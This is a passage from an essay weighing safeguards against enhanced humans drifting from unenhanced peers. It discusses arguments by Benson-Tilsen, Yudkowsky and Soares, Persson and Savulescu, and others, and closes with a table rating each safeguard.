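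Harris expects moral improvement to come mostly from education and better reasoning, because prejudices usually rest on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and still don't do it. Selfish enhancement is an example, since Ines could understand what she owed Paul and still keep the money.

### The case for enhancing people anyway

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human enhancement would make a disaster caused by AI less likely. He uses the *reversal test*, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed in *The Reversal Test* to detect bias towards the status quo. Few people think humanity would be safer if everyone became less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. So more intelligence would probably make people safer.

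The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the matter, and *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought. Benson-Tilsen mentions one possible answer to the test, which is that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so any rapid change might weaken society's control over dangerous technologies. The test also concerns the level of intelligence, whereas Paul's troubles come from the gap between him and Ines. Someone who fears a wider gap but would gladly accept a narrower one is not biased towards the present gap.

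Benson-Tilsen also expects extra intelligence to be more useful to people who want good results, because good results take more knowledge than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but helping one requires knowing where to cut. Persson and Savulescu start from almost the same observation and reach the opposite conclusion.

Which conclusion follows depends on what currently prevents harm. Extra intelligence would hardly help someone drive into a crowd, which is already easy, but it could give someone who wanted to design a deadly virus the ability they lacked. So Benson-Tilsen's argument is weakest for the disasters that Persson and Savulescu fear most.

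### Enhancing people to solve alignment

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion to their book on superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for enhancing human intelligence because researchers are not yet good enough at telling a real solution from an attractive mistake. Alchemists had the same trouble, but a mistake about superintelligent AI could kill everyone. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting bad plans to work. Yudkowsky and Soares think such people would be much safer than AI systems because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives as everyone else.

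Critics reply that this assumes what needs proving. Nobody knows how to make a mind far more intelligent while keeping its values fixed, whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

That reply is convincing about radical enhancement, but Yudkowsky and Soares propose only a modest kind. The developers of an AI system have to give it good values and keep them in place as it becomes more capable. Starting with a kind human leaves much less of that work to do. The enhanced person would also be only a short step beyond people who have already lived, as with Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 standard deviations.

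The plan therefore works only if some level of intelligence is high enough to solve alignment and low enough for human values to survive. There may be no such level. If solving alignment requires a mind as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond Paul, the researchers would have to go through the sort of change they were trying to make safe.

Paul would also have to decide whether to believe them. Suppose twenty enhanced researchers said they had found a safe design for a superintelligent AI and asked for permission to build it. He would face the same problem as with the soil research, but with much more at stake. A computer could check a mathematical proof, but the check wouldn't show whether the theorem captured what he meant by "safe".

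Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They want to start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They also insist that companies stop developing more powerful AI first, because the researchers might need decades. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that, with $200 million to $1 billion, laboratories could develop strong germline enhancement in 5 or 10 years, after which the children would still have to grow up.

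### Wide access

Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone who wants enhancement will be able to get it, partly because he thinks restricting it would be wrong and hard to enforce. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues that wide access would also make enhancement safer. Societies can usually control people who behave badly because the majority who disapprove are stronger. A few people with sole use of a powerful technology might escape this control, but if everyone can use it, the majority becomes stronger too.

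This is probably the best safeguard against selfish enhancement. If Paul took the treatment, he could follow Ines's explanations and check the accounts, and she would have more to lose if he left. But it might come too late for him. Germline engineering can't help an adult, so his enhanced allies would be children who would need twenty years to grow up, and Ines could secure her position in the meantime.

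Wide access would also give more ability to the few people who want to cause a catastrophe, and it would not prevent accidental changes in values. A treatment that slightly weakened affection would weaken it in everyone who took it, and eventually there might be no unaffected people left to notice the change.

### Choosing the right people

Yudkowsky and Soares want to choose who becomes more intelligent. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* also proposes this, and would look for kind people partly by interviewing candidates' friends and relatives and checking for physical signs of empathy. A commenter recommends looking for a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice, without hope of reward. Such a record seems especially useful against selfish enhancement because it shows how someone behaved when the checks on them were weak.

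Even good screening makes mistakes. Suppose 10 in 100 candidates would abuse their power, and the screening rejects 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. Only about 2.4 per cent of the people who passed would be dangerous, but a group of 30 people who passed would have about a 52 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous person.

The candidates' records would also come from lives among equals. Someone who has kept her promises to friends for forty years has never had to keep one to people who seemed as simple to her as small children. Her record also gives no protection if the treatment changes what she cares about. And whoever chose the candidates would have enormous power.

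### Enhancing a group together

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* also recommends enhancing several people together, because a single superintelligent person might develop in a strange direction or suffer from isolation. Members of a cohort could find flaws in each other's reasoning, which Paul can no longer do for Ines. A cohort would come closer to meeting Yudkowsky's condition that people should have grown up together. Its members might also notice an accidental change in one of them, unless it had happened to them all.

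But the cohort could turn into the close community that Benson-Tilsen fears. The commenter who compared commitment to staying in love worried about an agent growing alone. Couples stay close partly because each partner keeps responding as the other changes. If one becomes religious, the other argues or starts attending services too. The members of a cohort could do this for each other but not for the people they had left behind, so thirty enhanced people might stay devoted to one another while drifting away from everyone else.

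One remedy would be to enhance people in stages, so that there was somebody at every level in between. Ines could explain her research to someone slightly less intelligent, who could explain it to the next person, and so on down to Paul. But if each of ten people passed on 90 per cent of what they heard, only about 35 per cent would reach him, hardly more than he understood from Ines directly.

### Small steps and an earlier self

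The same commenter suggests that a mind should improve itself by changing small parts one at a time, and keep an earlier version that can examine the result and undo it. This would be fairly practical for an emulation, and is best suited to catching accidental changes. For example, an earlier Ines who loved her patients' letters would soon notice if the new Ines threw them away.

The judge has to be an early enough version, though, because small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose each version judges only the next one and overlooks any change that affects less than 2 per cent of its choices. If fifty changes each reduce agreement with the original by 1.5 per cent, the last version will have only about 47 per cent of that agreement left, and no judge will have objected. The commenter proposes that a much older version report to an intermediate one, which understands more and can still undo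 the changes. This would help with gradual drift, but the older version still couldn't judge how the newest one had applied their goals to things the older one had no concepts for.

An earlier version of Ines might also have the wrong interests. If she had always wanted most to be remembered, her earlier self might well approve of a successor who pursued fame more effectively at Paul's expense. To guard against selfish enhancement, a peer must be able to undo the change. That might mean deleting the later version, who would have strong reasons to resist and would probably be much better at arguing than the peer. The commenter says the arrangement works much better if each version is honest with its evaluator, but dishonesty is one of the problems the evaluator is supposed to detect.

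A person with an ordinary brain can't keep a copy of her earlier self for comparison. The closest substitute might be for Ines to write down, before her treatment, how she would decide a hundred difficult cases. Paul could then give her similar cases every few months and compare her answers. He would learn most from the early comparisons, before she could easily guess what he hoped to hear.

### Understanding one's own mind

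*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* relies on self-understanding to keep values stable. Someone with depression may want to enjoy things again but not know how. With enough insight and the right tools, they might be able to repair the cause.

The post also describes a patient who neglected everything else to keep pressing a button that activated an electrode in her brain. Its author worries more about traps that leave people capable, such as coming to care less about outsiders, than about traps like this one that make them helpless. To keep introspection working, the author would have any device in the brain regularly turn its results back into ordinary brain activity, but has no good design for one yet.

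Introspection could help Ines notice an accidental change while she still wanted to reverse it. It wouldn't make her less selfish, since many people know they are vain and don't mind. It could even make matters worse, because if she could find and alter the source of a feeling, she could also remove an inconvenient one, such as guilt about Paul. The language models in Stroganov's experiment were poor judges of their own changes, though people with better tools might do better.

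### Moral enhancement first

Persson and Savulescu would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. This would address selfish enhancement directly, but they admit that the techniques are "not imminent". *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* notes that philosophers also disagree about what counts as a moral improvement.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that withholding cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is available would delay moral enhancement too, because developing it may take more intelligent researchers. They would first offer cognitive enhancement only to people who work on moral enhancement. Once these researchers had succeeded, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first. This order is sensible, but it leaves the first group without the safeguard, and people who study moral enhancement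 are not necessarily good.

Hibbard proposes a similar condition as part of a new social contract. A mind could have intelligence far above the normal human level only if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of every other intelligent mind. He would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. He would also count dead people as extremely unhappy, so that a superintelligent mind could never improve its score by killing unhappy people.

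This might suit a machine whose designers could choose its motives. They could only test Ines's motives, and she would know what they wanted to see. Hibbard also relies on how satisfied people say they are, so Ines might keep the contract by teaching Paul to expect very little.

Moral enhancement could itself separate Ines from Paul. Persson and Savulescu accept that more altruism and a stronger sense of justice would weaken family ties to the extent that those ties lead to favouritism. If only Ines had such a treatment, it could end her friendship with Paul, just as a debunking argument could.

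### Which safeguard helps with which cause

Nobody has tried any of these safeguards on a radically enhanced person, so any judgement of how well each would work against each cause of divergence is rough, even assuming competent use.

| Safeguard | Accidental change in goals | New concepts | Solitary reflection | Low regard for peers | Less need for peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | No help | Helps peers who also enhance | Helps peers who also enhance | Helps | Helps most, if it comes in time |
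| Choosing people by their record | No help | No help | Little help | Helps | Helps |
| Enhancing a cohort together | Helps if the change doesn't affect everyone | Helps only within the cohort | Helps, but members may share mistakes | May make it worse | May make it worse |
| Small steps and an earlier judge | Helps most | Little help | Helps while the judge can follow | Helps a little | Helps only if a peer can undo the change |
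| Stronger introspection | Helps if the agent still wants to reverse it | No help | Little help | No help | No help |
| Moral enhancement first | No help | No help | Little help | Helps, if it works | Helps, if it works |
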